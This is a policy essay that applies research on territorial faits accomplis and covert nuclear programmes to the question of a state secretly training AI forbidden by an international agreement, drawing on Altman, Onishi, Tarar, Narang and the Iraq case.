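# Fait accompli strategies and racing to finish prohibited AI development

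## What is a fait accompli, and what would one in AI look like?

A fait accompli (French for "accomplished fact") is a limited gain that a state takes unilaterally, hoping its opponent will accept the loss instead of escalating. Most research on the strategy concerns land. One state occupies an island or a strip of border before anyone can object, and its neighbour must decide whether the place is worth a war. The same strategy could arise under a treaty or similar agreement between states that limits AI training or research. A state that had promised not to build a certain kind of system could build it in secret, leaving the other parties to decide how to respond once it exists. Whether a state would have good reason to try this depends on what it would gain, how likely the others are to catch it before it finishes, and what they could still do afterwards. The terms of the agreement can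 change all three to some degree.

### Brute force, coercion and the fait accompli

In *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017), the political scientist Dan Altman distinguishes the fait accompli from brute force and coercion, two better-known ways of getting something from an unwilling opponent. Suppose an armed man wants someone else's wallet. If he shoots the owner and takes it, he is using brute force. If he points the gun and demands it, he is using coercion, because the owner hands it over to avoid something worse. If he snatches it and bets that the owner won't fight an armed man to get it back, he is using a fait accompli. The owner can still resist, but he never had a demand to refuse, and he can only decide what to do after the wallet is gone.

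A fait accompli is a sensible bet only if the prize is small compared with the cost of a fight. A man who lets his wallet go might well fight for his house. This is why the definition includes the word "limited". That word fits AI awkwardly, because some systems that an agreement might forbid would be worth far more to their owner than a strip of border land.

After a fait accompli, it is too late for the victim to deter the act by threatening a response. It has to turn to compellence, a threat meant to make a state do something, including undo what it has already done. Thomas Schelling, the economist and nuclear strategist who coined the term in *Arms and Influence* (1966), thought compellence was harder than deterrence. An opponent can obey a deterrent threat by doing nothing, and can later say it never meant to act. To obey a compellent threat, it has to change course in public and under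 pressure, which is humiliating. A compellent threat also needs a deadline, since otherwise the opponent can keep delaying, and a clear statement of how much compliance is enough. A government that gives way once may also reasonably fear further demands. Schelling relied more on reasoning and examples than on counts of cases, but his reasoning applies directly to a state that has already finished a forbidden AI system.

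### Training runs, compute and weights

Engineers train a modern AI model rather than writing it line by line. They start with a huge set of numbers, called weights, and a program gradually adjusts them until the model performs well on its training data. This process is called a training run. A leading model has hundreds of billions or trillions of weights, and when the run ends they are a file that anyone with access can copy. At two bytes per weight, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

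The expensive part is compute, meaning the chips used to train and run AI systems and the calculations they perform. Analysts measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations, such as multiplications, that it performs. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert computing capacity into H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. A run's total FLOP is the number of chips times their speed times the length of the run. Epoch AI, in *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get*, estimated that 27 million H100-equivalents running for 100 days would perform about 3 × 10^29 FLOP, which is roughly 1.3 × 10^15 FLOP per chip per second. At that speed, a thousand chips would need nine days to perform 10^24 FLOP, and sixteen chips would need about a year and a half.

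### What an AI agreement would forbid

As of December 2026, no binding international limit on AI training exists. At a summit in Washington in September, China and the United States agreed on a channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI, but the meeting produced no major breakthroughs (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). The dialogue covers methods for testing models and direct alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that it contains no commitment to slow development.

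After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). By late November, neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The agreement concerns the use of AI systems and does not limit training them.

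The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. A binding limit is unlikely to result, because Washington planned to press the other members not to create new AI oversight bodies, according to Stan (2026) in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*. Britain hopes to use its own G20 presidency to broker a global agreement, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. In June, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) saw "little sign" of an AI arms control agreement between the two powers, and the autumn's diplomacy has not changed that. Nobody has therefore seen a state break a limit on AI training, and the evidence about how one might do it consists of proposals, estimates, formal models, and older cases from territorial disputes and weapons programmes.

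The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) to end in human extinction if built with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a full draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft gives a separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, which is further training of an existing model. These limits are low, since by 2025 developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP, beginning with GPT-4. The draft would also forbid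 anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored facility, and it would restrict research on more efficient training methods, on training spread across many sites and on better AI chips. Current models and narrow applications such as self-driving cars would stay in use. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

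Plan A, which the forecasting group behind AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* released in July 2026, would allow much more. As Scott Alexander (2026) describes it in *Introducing Plan A*, the United States and China jointly control the supply of new chips, track down existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that each side's auditors can inspect. Companies continue to train models there, under a capability limit that the two governments raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the most gifted humans and spend roughly a decade on safety research, and superintelligence is delayed until around 2040. The plan rules out "intelligence explosions", in which AI systems speed up AI research faster than people can follow, and lets each country regulate its own firms, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

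It is less clear what else Plan A would forbid. Researchers would have to publish their work, and governments would review it, discuss it, and perhaps agree on a ban. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disagreements over what to ban. Its example comes from the scenario itself, in which a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on models that keep learning while in use. These models would have huge economic value, but testing them before release would tell inspectors much less about how they would behave later. This matters for a fait accompli because a state can deny wrongdoing more easily when the rule is unsettled than when it has exceeded a fixed numerical limit, and other governments may be glad of the excuse to let the matter drop.

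### A hypothetical case

Suppose two rivals, A and B, have signed something like the MIRI draft, and A's government decides it wants a forbidden model. A could withdraw lawfully, but that takes twelve months' notice, during which the other parties may act to ensure that A does not keep the means to build superintelligence. A could also break the agreement and train the model openly. Scher and colleagues concede that methods for detecting secret violations do not prevent open ones, and they rely on sanctions and, in extreme cases, more forceful disruption to deal with those. Any dash to a forbidden capability, secret or open, is a breakout. A chooses a secret breakout and sets up a covert project, a hidden state programme of forbidden AI development.

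The case has four stages. In the first, preparation, A gathers chips, electricity and staff. This can start before A has signed anything. *Additional research for Plan A* considers a Chinese effort to divert chips that begins a year before the deal. The amount that could stay hidden is uncertain, but the AI Futures Project's estimate, cited by Alexander, is about 1.5 percent of existing chips. Under the MIRI draft, keeping seventeen H100s together in an undeclared building would violate the treaty once it was in force. If an agreement limited only training, the same stockpile would be legal until the training run began.

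That difference affects the response window, the time between the start of a violation and the point when a response can no longer restore the other side's position. Under a rule against undeclared chips, the violation starts earlier, so the window is longer. The rule could also serve as a tripwire, which makes a response likely as soon as someone takes a defined early step, provided that B and its partners have decided in advance what they will do when they find such a building.

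Training comes next, and may take weeks or many months depending on how many chips A has hidden. If B finds out during training, its threat is technically compellent, since B wants A to stop forbidden work it has already started. But the demand, to switch the machines off and let inspectors in, is fairly simple. Because developers save copies of the weights during a run, an unfinished model has some value, but A does not yet have what it broke the agreement to get.

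Once A finishes training the prohibited model, the weights exist, and it is no longer enough for B to ask A to stop. B has to ask A to destroy the weights file, or ask for control of the chips that could run it.

In the last stage, A uses the model, perhaps to develop weapons, break into foreign networks or design its successor. The response window closes at some point during these stages, though not necessarily when the model is finished. If A's secret model is no better than the ones B already has, B may have months or years to respond. If it is a superintelligence, it might soon give A a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on rivals, and B's time to respond could run out almost as soon as training ends.

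Once A has the model, it can reveal what it has done and dare B to react. This is a fait accompli in Altman's sense, because A wants B to know about the gain and decide that undoing it isn't worth it. A might offer to stop there, or propose new limits that would let it keep the model. Alternatively, A can use the model in secret to build a lead that B learns about too late. This strategy doesn't depend on B's acceptance, and if the lead becomes decisive, the result is closer to brute force than to a fait accompli.

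The two strategies also carry different risks. A state that plans to reveal its model has to keep the secret only until the model is finished. A state that plans to win by using its model secretly has to keep the secret for longer, and its project has to progress fast enough to matter. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of meeting both conditions at under 10 percent in its own scenario, and concludes that the attempt would not be worthwhile. A reader replied that the agreement slows the rival down, so a state could come out ahead by signing and cheating even if its covert project never won anything. The rival may also be cheating. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one commenter imagined both governments learning of a very efficient way to build superintelligence, so that each could run forbidden systems without the other knowing.

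A can also lose control of the timing. If B discovers the finished model before A is ready to announce it, A has to defend the fait accompli, perhaps before it has decided what to offer.

In each version, A hides the act itself until it is complete. In a territorial fait accompli, by contrast, a government may plan in secret, but the seizure is usually visible. When Argentina landed troops on the Falkland Islands in April 1982, Britain soon knew what it had lost and how far the Argentine forces had gone. That visibility helps the side taking the territory, because the victim can judge whether the loss is small enough to accept. But B may not know how capable a hidden model is, how many copies exist or whether A is already training a better one, and A cannot easily reassure B without opening the covert project to inspection. B might underestimate the danger and let the matter go, or it might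 assume the worst and escalate over a gain it would have tolerated if it had known how large it was.

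## How often do states keep what they seize, and why do they seize it without asking?

Since the First World War, states have seized territory far more often than they have obtained it by threats. Altman's *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* counts 112 seizures by fait accompli between 1918 and 2016, but only 13 cases in which a publicly declared threat persuaded a state to give up territory. An earlier draft, with data to 2015, had slightly lower totals (105 and 12) and showed an even larger disparity since 1945, with 75 seizures and one cession.

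Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, sorts the cases by what the challenger was after. An attempt to conquer a whole country, such as Iraq's conquest of Kuwait in 1990, counts as brute force. An attempt to take part of one, such as Crimea in 2014, is a land grab, which he treats as a fait accompli. A transfer of land that a state agrees to under threat, such as Germany's acquisition of the Sudetenland in 1938, is a coerced cession. This makes the cases easy to count, but it uses the size of the target as a stand-in for the challenger's intentions. Seizing one province could still count as a fait accompli even if the government fully expected a war over it.

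In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, Altman (2020) finds that before 1945 a challenger often started a war and then occupied large territories, whereas today it more often seizes a small region and tries to avoid a war. Challengers have increasingly picked places with few inhabitants and no garrison, where a seizure is less likely to provoke a fight. When The Economist left small islands and unpopulated areas out of Altman's data, violent bids for territory fell from roughly one a year to almost none. Altman's book *Taking Territory* (2026) covers 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024. It attributes many of the wars since 1945 to faits accomplis that went wrong, according to the Dickey Center's summary of the book, *Dan Altman* (2026).

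It is harder to say how often the taker keeps the land, because these totals cover how states took it, not how long they held it. The best figures are for islands. Altman counted 36 island seizures since 1918, of which only the Falklands led to war, and in no case did a third country fire a shot to defend the victim. That record might encourage a government that wants an island, but a state that avoids war can still lose the island if the victim negotiates its return or quietly retakes it. Seizing larger or better defended places is riskier. In 1999 Pakistan moved troops into mountain posts near Kargil, in Kashmir, that Indian soldiers had left for the winter. India fought for about two months to retake the posts, although both countries had nuclear weapons.

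### Crimea and the Falklands

In late February 2014, days after Ukraine's president fled the country, Russian soldiers without insignia occupied the regional parliament in Crimea and surrounded Ukrainian bases. Russia had not demanded the peninsula or threatened war if Ukraine refused. The new government in Kyiv had few troops ready to fight and feared that shooting would give Russia a pretext for a wider invasion, so its forces in Crimea put up little resistance. Russia annexed the territory on 18 March.

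Russia kept Crimea, but Ukraine never accepted the loss and most governments refused to recognise the annexation. The political scientist Joseph O'Mahoney finds that wars are increasingly faits accomplis and that other states often don't recognise the results as legal. Crimea therefore counts as a success mainly in the sense that nobody reversed the annexation at the time. Russia still held it in February 2022, when it invaded the rest of Ukraine.

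Argentina's military government made a similar bet and lost when it seized the Falkland Islands in April 1982. It thought Britain had more pressing concerns than islands thousands of miles away, saw that Margaret Thatcher's government was cutting the navy to save money, and expected the United States to stay neutral. In *既成事実化への対応策としての強要・強制外交* ("Compellence and coercive diplomacy as responses to faits accomplis"), a study for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, Onishi (2023) notes that Argentina had made no preparations to defend the islands against a British return. The original plan was to expel the small garrison, withdraw the landing force, and put the islands under international administration while diplomats negotiated a settlement that recognised Argentine sovereignty. But the public was so enthusiastic that the head of the junta promised Argentina would never leave.

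American mediators repeatedly warned the junta that Britain was preparing to fight and would win, but the junta didn't believe them. Once the fighting began, the junta overestimated the damage it was doing to the British. It was still ordering its troops on the islands to resist when they reported that they had no choice but to surrender.

The Falklands had a resident population and a garrison, the two features that Altman associates with a higher risk of war. But Crimea had far more people and soldiers, and Ukraine did not fight for it. Britain's ability to retake the islands and its government's willingness to do so seem to have mattered more. Ukraine in 2014 had neither the forces to retake Crimea nor much prospect of help.

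### Threats to reverse a seizure

A victim that wants its territory back can fight for it or threaten to. Onishi studied how often threats work and found ten relevant cases between the end of the Second World War and 2001. The threat worked in only one, the Cuban missile crisis. He drew the cases from a dataset of 210 military threats made between 1918 and 2001, in which one state demanded that another do something. From the 104 made after the war, he kept disputes between states in which one had already changed the status quo and wanted the change to last. This excluded coups, demands to stop a change still under way, and most seizures of ships and hostages. He included changes made by large-scale military force as well as bloodless ones.

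| Case | What the first state did | Why it refused to undo it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buraimi, 1952 | Saudi Arabia occupied an oasis on the border of Oman and Abu Dhabi | Expected no attack | Britain retook it in 1955 |
| Suez, 1956 | Egypt nationalised the canal | Expected no attack; thought it could resist; could not back down | Britain and France attacked, then stopped; Egypt kept the canal |
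| Cuba, 1962 | The Soviet Union installed missiles | It complied | The Soviet Union removed them |
| Rann of Kutch, 1965 | Pakistan occupied Kanjarkot | Thought it could resist | Arbitrators gave Kanjarkot to Pakistan |
| Straits of Tiran, 1967 | Egypt closed the straits to Israel | Expected no attack; thought it could resist | Israel attacked and reopened them |
| Sinai, 1969 | Israel held land it had taken in 1967 | Thought it could resist | Egypt fought and failed to recover it |
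| Bekaa Valley, 1981 | Syria deployed anti-aircraft missiles | Expected no attack | Israel destroyed them in 1982 |
| Falklands, 1982 | Argentina occupied the islands | Expected no attack; thought it could resist; could not back down | Britain retook them |
| Kuwait, 1990 | Iraq invaded and annexed the country | Thought it could resist | A coalition expelled Iraq |
| Badme, 1998 | Eritrea occupied a disputed border area | Thought it could resist | Ethiopia retook it in 1999 |

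Threats in the whole dataset succeeded 41.4 percent of the time, and those after the Second World War 33.3 percent of the time. One success in ten is a much lower rate, but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance. If the true chance of success were one in three and the cases were independent, a result this bad or worse would occur about 10 percent of the time.

Seven of the ten states in the table ended up without what they had taken. The Soviet Union gave up its gain, and six of the nine states that defied a threat later lost theirs to force. Threats usually failed to reverse a fait accompli, but carrying them out often reversed it.

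Onishi's first explanation, which fits five of the nine failures, is that the taker did not expect the other side to use force. Often it was counting on an ally to hold the victim back. Saudi Arabia asked the United States to restrain Britain, and Syria expected Washington to restrain Israel. In 1956 Gamal Abdel Nasser, Egypt's president, reasoned that Britain was most likely to attack straight after he nationalised the canal, but that it would have too few forces in the Mediterranean to do so then. He was so sure of this that he took the final British and French ultimatum for a bluff. The second explanation, which fits seven cases, is that the taker thought it could hold its own in a fight. Saddam Hussein believed the Americans would leave if they lost one soldier for every four Iraqis, and Eritrea's president said withdrawing from Badme was as unthinkable as the sun not rising. The third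 is that success made retreat too politically dangerous at home, as in Argentina and in Egypt, where the nationalisation was so popular that giving in would probably have brought Nasser down.

The third explanation never appears without one of the others, so these cases can't show whether popularity alone would make a government refuse. The first two are familiar reasons for threats to fail. Onishi argues that they are common here because states that expect a strong response don't attempt a fait accompli. Those that go ahead are disproportionately optimistic about the response, which makes them hard to frighten. In at least five of the cases, the taker had formed its view of the other side before it acted and kept that view despite new evidence.

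Cuba is the case most like a covert AI project. The Soviet Union was secretly building up a military capability and planned to announce it later, but American reconnaissance aircraft found the missile sites first. No crowd in Moscow had celebrated the missiles, which may have made it easier for Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, to remove them. To get them removed, the United States promised not to invade Cuba and agreed to withdraw its own missiles from Turkey, but it also threatened to attack if the Soviet Union didn't agree within 24 hours.

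### Why a state might not ask first

A state that wants a piece of land could demand it and avoid the risk of seizing it. States often don't, partly because, as Altman points out, a demand works only if the victim believes the threat behind it. A seizure can succeed even when the victim would not have believed a threat, although credibility helps afterwards to deter attempts to retake the land. A demand also gives up the chance of surprise. And it requires a concession from the victim, when a government finds it much easier to protest the loss of an island for decades, without ever signing it away, than to hand it over. Finally, challengers can keep their aims small enough that the victim has little reason to fight.

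Seizure also changes who has to start the fighting. The challenger must cross a border or attack a garrison to get what it wants, but it can then stay where it is, and the victim has to attack to take back what it lost. Maass (2021), in *Salami Tactics*, a study of how states expand through a series of small faits accomplis, explains that the victim must then weigh starting a war against accepting a loss that may be easier to bear. He quotes the political scientists Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who wrote that "the former defender is now the potential challenger".

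This explains why a victim might give way, but not quite why the two sides fail to reach a deal beforehand, given that both can see what is likely to happen. Ahmer Tarar's *A Strategic Logic of the Military Fait Accompli* (2016) takes up that question with a formal model. Hastey's *Faits Accomplis in the Shadow of Shifting Power* (2020) describes the model as having one state that is satisfied with the present division of some good and another that is not. The dissatisfied state can open negotiations or seize part of the good, and the balance of power between the two stays fixed.

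In a simplified version, a defender holds all of a territory worth 1, and a challenger would win a war over it with probability *p*. War would subtract *c* from the defender's payoff, and a seizure would subtract *k* from the challenger's. The defender's expected payoff from fighting is 1 − *p* − *c*, so it would rather lose any share up to *p* + *c* than go to war. The challenger can therefore seize that much, for a net payoff of *p* + *c* − *k*.

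Let *p* be 0.30, *c* 0.15 and *k* 0.05. The challenger can then seize 45 percent of the territory without provoking a war, but the operation uses up the equivalent of 5 percent, leaving a net gain of 40. Both sides would do better if the defender offered the challenger 42 percent, because the challenger would have 42 instead of 40 and the defender would keep 58 instead of 55. A seizure wastes resources that the two sides could have shared, so if each knew everything about the other, they should make a deal.

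Now suppose the defender doesn't know how much a seizure would harm the challenger. The harm might equal 5 percent of the territory's value, as before, or 25 percent. Seizing 45 percent would be worth 40 percent to the challenger in the first case and only 20 in the second. An offer of 40 percent would satisfy either kind of challenger. An offer of 20 percent would satisfy only the kind that a seizure would harm more, and the other would seize 45 percent. The smaller offer leaves the defender with 80 percent if it works and 55 if it fails, while the larger offer leaves it with 60 for certain. On average, the smaller offer leaves the defender with more unless the chance that a seizure would do the challenger only 5 percent harm is above 80 percent in the defender's estimate. A reasonable defender will therefore sometimes offer too little and lose territory to a seizure.

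Surprise can prevent a deal even when neither side is uncertain about costs. Suppose a sudden seizure costs the challenger 5 percent, but a seizure the defender has prepared for costs 25 percent. If the challenger opens talks, the defender can reinforce the border during them and then need to offer only 20 percent. Both sides would prefer a deal at 42 percent to a seizure, but the defender can't credibly promise not to use the time to prepare, so the challenger does better to seize at once. An article in War on the Rocks therefore describes Tarar's explanation as a commitment problem.

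Wars follow when the challenger misjudges the defender. If war would cost the defender only 5 percent, it will tolerate losing up to 35 percent. A challenger that doesn't know the defender's cost of war can safely seize 35 percent, for a net gain of 30, or try for 45. Suppose that war would cost the challenger 15 percent on top of the cost of the seizure, leaving it with an expected 10. It should then try for 45 if it is more than two-thirds confident that the defender won't fight. A challenger following this rule would be acting sensibly but would still end up in a war up to a third of the time. The junta's beliefs about Britain fit this pattern, except that it kept to them long after the evidence had changed.

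Hastey adds a balance of power that shifts over time. In his model, any shift in a rising state's favour can lead it to seize something, even before it is about as strong as its rival, provided that it loses little enough by doing so. The conditions for a preventive war by the declining state are also easier to meet than in earlier models.

### Selection effects and the meaning of the term

Comparing 112 seizures with thirteen cessions may understate how often coercion works. Altman counts only publicly declared threats, which leaves out private threats and cases where a state gives up land unprompted because it knows what a stronger neighbour could do. Private threats would have to be very common to reverse the comparison, but they could narrow the gap.

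The success rate of small seizures is also a poor guide to how a randomly chosen one would turn out, because challengers look for places they expect to get away with taking, such as empty islands and unguarded valleys. Altman's data leave out every place that a government considered seizing and then left alone, so they can't be used to estimate what share of tempted governments go ahead. Deterrence may have worked in many of those missing cases.

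Onishi's sample has a different bias. It contains only disputes in which the victim made a military threat, so it omits victims that quietly accepted their loss or attacked without making a demand. Its finding that seven out of ten takers lost their gains is therefore a poor guide to faits accomplis in general. The study also leaves out demands to stop a change that was still under way, so it can't show whether stopping a change is easier than reversing it, as Schelling's reasoning would suggest.

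Analysts also disagree about what counts as a fait accompli. The military analyst Kofman (2020), in *Getting the Fait Accompli Problem Right in U.S. Strategy*, objects that American defence planners have stretched the term to cover large invasions. A quick conquest of Taiwan, for instance, would be a fait accompli for the United States in the everyday sense. But it would be brute force in the stricter sense, because the attacker would have to defeat Taiwan and could hardly expect it to relent. Altman's own Taiwan scenarios involve outlying islands such as Kinmen and Matsu. The choice of definition also affects the evidence, since the invasion of Kuwait is one of Onishi's ten faits accomplis but Altman's example of brute force.

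I don't think this is only a quarrel over words.

Small seizures often succeed because they are small, so a government that thinks of an invasion as a fait accompli may wrongly expect it to succeed as often.

### Which conditions might not hold for AI

A modest breach of an AI agreement could resemble a typical land grab. A model slightly over the MIRI draft's training limit would be illegal but weaker than many that already exist, and the other parties might well decide it wasn't worth a confrontation. A state could then go a little further, especially if the rule was vague. Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, found that red lines with grey areas are particularly vulnerable to this strategy.

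A state that expected superintelligence to give its rival a decisive advantage would have as much reason to fight as a state facing invasion, so Kofman's distinction applies, and the record of island seizures offers little guidance. The model also fits poorly because it assumes a fixed balance of power, and a powerful AI system might change who would win the next war, which an island rarely does. In the example above, if finishing the system raised the violator's chance of winning a war from 30 to 60 percent, the share that the defender would give up to avoid war would rise from 45 to 75 percent. This would give the violator more reason to finish and the defender more reason to act before it did.

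Whether a victim responds at once depends on the territory's value and how visible the seizure is, according to The National Interest's *South China Sea*. A government that doesn't know it has lost anything can't be deterred by the burden of starting a fight. Visibility also affects why states seize land. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that since 1945 the material or ethnic value of land has explained rather little, and that people more often seize territory to be seen seizing it, in many cases because military officers want to advance their careers. *Land Grabs are Domestic Politics by Other Means*, a dissertation, similarly finds that turbulence at home makes land grabs more likely. A covert AI project offers no public triumph until its government reveals it, so some of the motives behind the 112 seizures would be weaker for AI, while the military and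 economic motives could be much stronger.

It is harder to predict whether the other parties would show restraint. No outsider has fought over a stolen island in the past century, which bodes badly for any agreement that relies on a coalition to punish violators. The coalition that formed over Kuwait may be a closer comparison, because a dangerous AI system could threaten every country, while an island seizure harms only one. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The United States and China both have them, and either could reasonably expect the other to hesitate before attacking it over a computer model. Nasser and the junta ignored threats because they expected similar hesitation, and a nuclear state would have better grounds for expecting it. Altman thinks tripwires are often the best way to deter a fait accompli, because a general promise to respond may not be believable when the loss is small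 and a war could be catastrophic.

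## Have states rushed to finish weapons that others were trying to stop?

Weapons programmes are a closer match than land grabs for a covert AI project, because a forbidden weapon takes time to build, and other states can use that time to find the work and stop it. Governments have sometimes hurried to finish or test weapons ahead of a limit or an attack. But only Iraq in 1990 clearly hurried because it hoped the finished weapon would protect it, and it did not finish in time. North Korea after 2003 is a partial second example.

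### Four routes to a nuclear weapon

In *Seeking the Bomb* (2022), the political scientist Vipin Narang classifies the ways states have pursued nuclear weapons. Sprinters build a bomb as fast as they can and make little effort to disguise their aim. Hiders put secrecy ahead of speed. Sheltered pursuers rely on a great power that tolerates the programme and keeps others from interfering, usually because it needs the state for something else. For example, the United States tolerated Pakistan's programme in the 1980s because it wanted Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. Hedgers assemble some of the technology and expertise but stop short of a weapon, so they can build one later if they decide to.

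Narang finds 29 states that seriously explored or pursued nuclear weapons. Many changed strategy, so his list has 46 entries. The table below counts each state once under each strategy it used.

| Strategy | States that used it | States that reached a bomb while using it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging | 22 | 0 |
| Sprinting | 6 | 6 |
| Sheltered pursuit | 4 | 3 |
| Hiding | 10 | 1 |

Narang writes that 19 states actively tried to build a weapon and ten succeeded, although his list contains only 18 that tried.

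The success rates depend on the kind of state as well as the strategy. The sprinters were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and India, and nobody could easily have stopped any of them. A state that has no protector and that others can attack or sanction can only hide. Some states also changed strategy partway through a programme. China started under Soviet protection and sprinted after losing it. Pakistan hid from 1972 to 1979 and then gained American protection, so it counts as a hider that didn't finish, even though it got the bomb.

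### Why hiders aim for a fait accompli

A hider expects sanctions or an attack if others discover its programme, but it thinks they will have to accept the weapon if it finishes first. This belief has some basis. According to Narang, no state has ever tried to destroy another's small nuclear arsenal, because an attacker could not be sure how many weapons there were or whether a strike would destroy them all. The danger to the hider is therefore greatest just before it finishes. Israel bombed a nearly complete Syrian reactor in September 2007, probably a few weeks before Syria would have loaded the fuel.

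A government may also think it can survive failure. Narang explains in MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear* that leaders often expect that if they are discovered, they will lose the programme but stay in power. Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, lost the reactor and ruled for another 17 years. A small chance of a very large gain can then look worth taking, which may be why ten states tried a strategy with such a poor record.

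Finishing a bomb doesn't immediately end a state's disputes. Narang compared how many armed disputes new nuclear states had in the two decades before and after they got the bomb, leaving out the United States and the Soviet Union. Disputes became more common in the decade before and stayed common for about a decade after. The new nuclear states may have started some of these disputes themselves, since a bomb can make a government bolder. But even a state whose arsenal is safe from attack may face years of disputes over it.

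Most hiders failed because a secret programme takes a long time and each year gives other countries another chance to find it. Once it is found, a peaceful explanation is hard to believe, because a country with an innocent programme would have had little reason to hide it. South Africa was the only hider to finish a weapon, in about 1979. The United States suspected the programme, but had poor intelligence coverage of the Southern Hemisphere and little concrete information. In 1977 South Africa called off a planned underground test under foreign pressure after a Soviet satellite had spotted the site. It went on to build six bombs, dismantled them as apartheid was ending, and told the world in 1993. South Africa never openly confronted other governments with a finished weapon, so it did not carry out a fait accompli in the strict sense.

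One success in ten is weak evidence about the odds. If the ten cases were independent attempts at the same task, the true chance of success could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. They weren't independent, since the United States and Israel were behind much of the effort to catch the hiders. The success rate also depends on how states are classified. Israel passed off its reactor complex as a textile factory, and counting it as a hider instead of a sheltered state would nearly double the hiders' success rate. Switzer (2024), in a review of *Seeking the Bomb*, calls Narang's theory of how states choose among the strategies a heuristic, not a testable statistical model. Shaw (2022), in another review, notes that the theory covers only states that seriously considered nuclear weapons, so it can't explain why most countries never did.

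### Iraq, 1990–91

Iraq worked on nuclear weapons slowly and in secret before it began to rush. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq secretly began trying to enrich uranium, or raise the share of the isotope that a bomb needs. Davis and Kay, in *Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program*, estimate that the effort employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. Iraq had promised in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) not to build nuclear weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks compliance, visited the sites that Iraq had declared and found nothing wrong. The IAEA later wrote that the press had speculated about secret work, but nobody had given the agency hard information. The CIA suspected a weapons programme but missed much of the enrichment work.

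Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, and the United States began assembling a coalition against it. In mid-August, Iraq's leaders ordered a crash programme to build a nuclear bomb. Albright (2002) writes in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* that scientists were to extract the highly enriched uranium from Iraq's research reactor fuel and finish a bomb within six months. France and the Soviet Union had supplied the fuel, which Iraq held legally under IAEA seals. It contained enough uranium for one bomb, or perhaps two. Iraq planned to divert the fuel after a routine inspection in November, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, presumably to have as long as possible before the next inspection.

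When the coalition began bombing in January 1991, Iraqi scientists had not yet extracted any uranium from the fuel. Albright judges that they were several months behind and would have needed until at least the summer. Other governments learned of the crash programme only in August 1995, when Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the programme, defected to Jordan. A CIA assessment of Iraq's prewar capabilities had described this route to a bomb but rated it much less likely than a slower one.

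Narang describes the crash programme as an emergency measure to deter the United States from overthrowing the regime. Iraq rushed to protect itself only after creating the danger, and the coalition controlled the deadline. Even a finished bomb would have given Iraq little protection. It would have been too large for Iraq's existing missiles, and to deter anyone Iraq would have had to reveal it and persuade the Americans that it worked. Taking the fuel would also have endangered the slow programme, because inspectors would have noticed the loss on their next visit and started looking elsewhere.

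Analysts disagree about what Iraq's slow programme would have achieved if Iraq had stayed out of Kuwait. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* (1998) judges that it would probably have produced a small arsenal by the mid-1990s. The political scientist Jacques Hymans thinks it would have failed anyway because of bad management. Narang takes a middle view, that the programme still needed years of work.

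Because Iraq never finished a bomb, its case can't show whether having one would have deterred the coalition. But concealment did change how other governments treated Iraq, which suggests that a government may not be believed when it gives up a covert project. After the war, Iraq buried enrichment equipment, dug it up again and drove it from site to site. According to FAS's *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, inspectors once photographed a convoy trying to leave by the back of a military camp while guards kept them out at the front. By the late 1990s Iraq had almost no nuclear programme left, but its record helped persuade the Bush administration that it was still hiding one, and the United States invaded in 2003.

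### North Korea, 2003–2006

Under a 1994 deal with the United States, the Agreed Framework, North Korea froze the reactor at Yongbyon that could supply it with plutonium. During the freeze, North Korea pursued a second route to a bomb, using uranium. The United States, meanwhile, was late delivering what it had promised in return for the freeze. American officials confronted North Korea over the uranium work in October 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, and on 10 January 2003 it announced it would leave the NPT the next day. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea argued that it had already served nearly all of it in 1993, when it announced its withdrawal and then suspended it.

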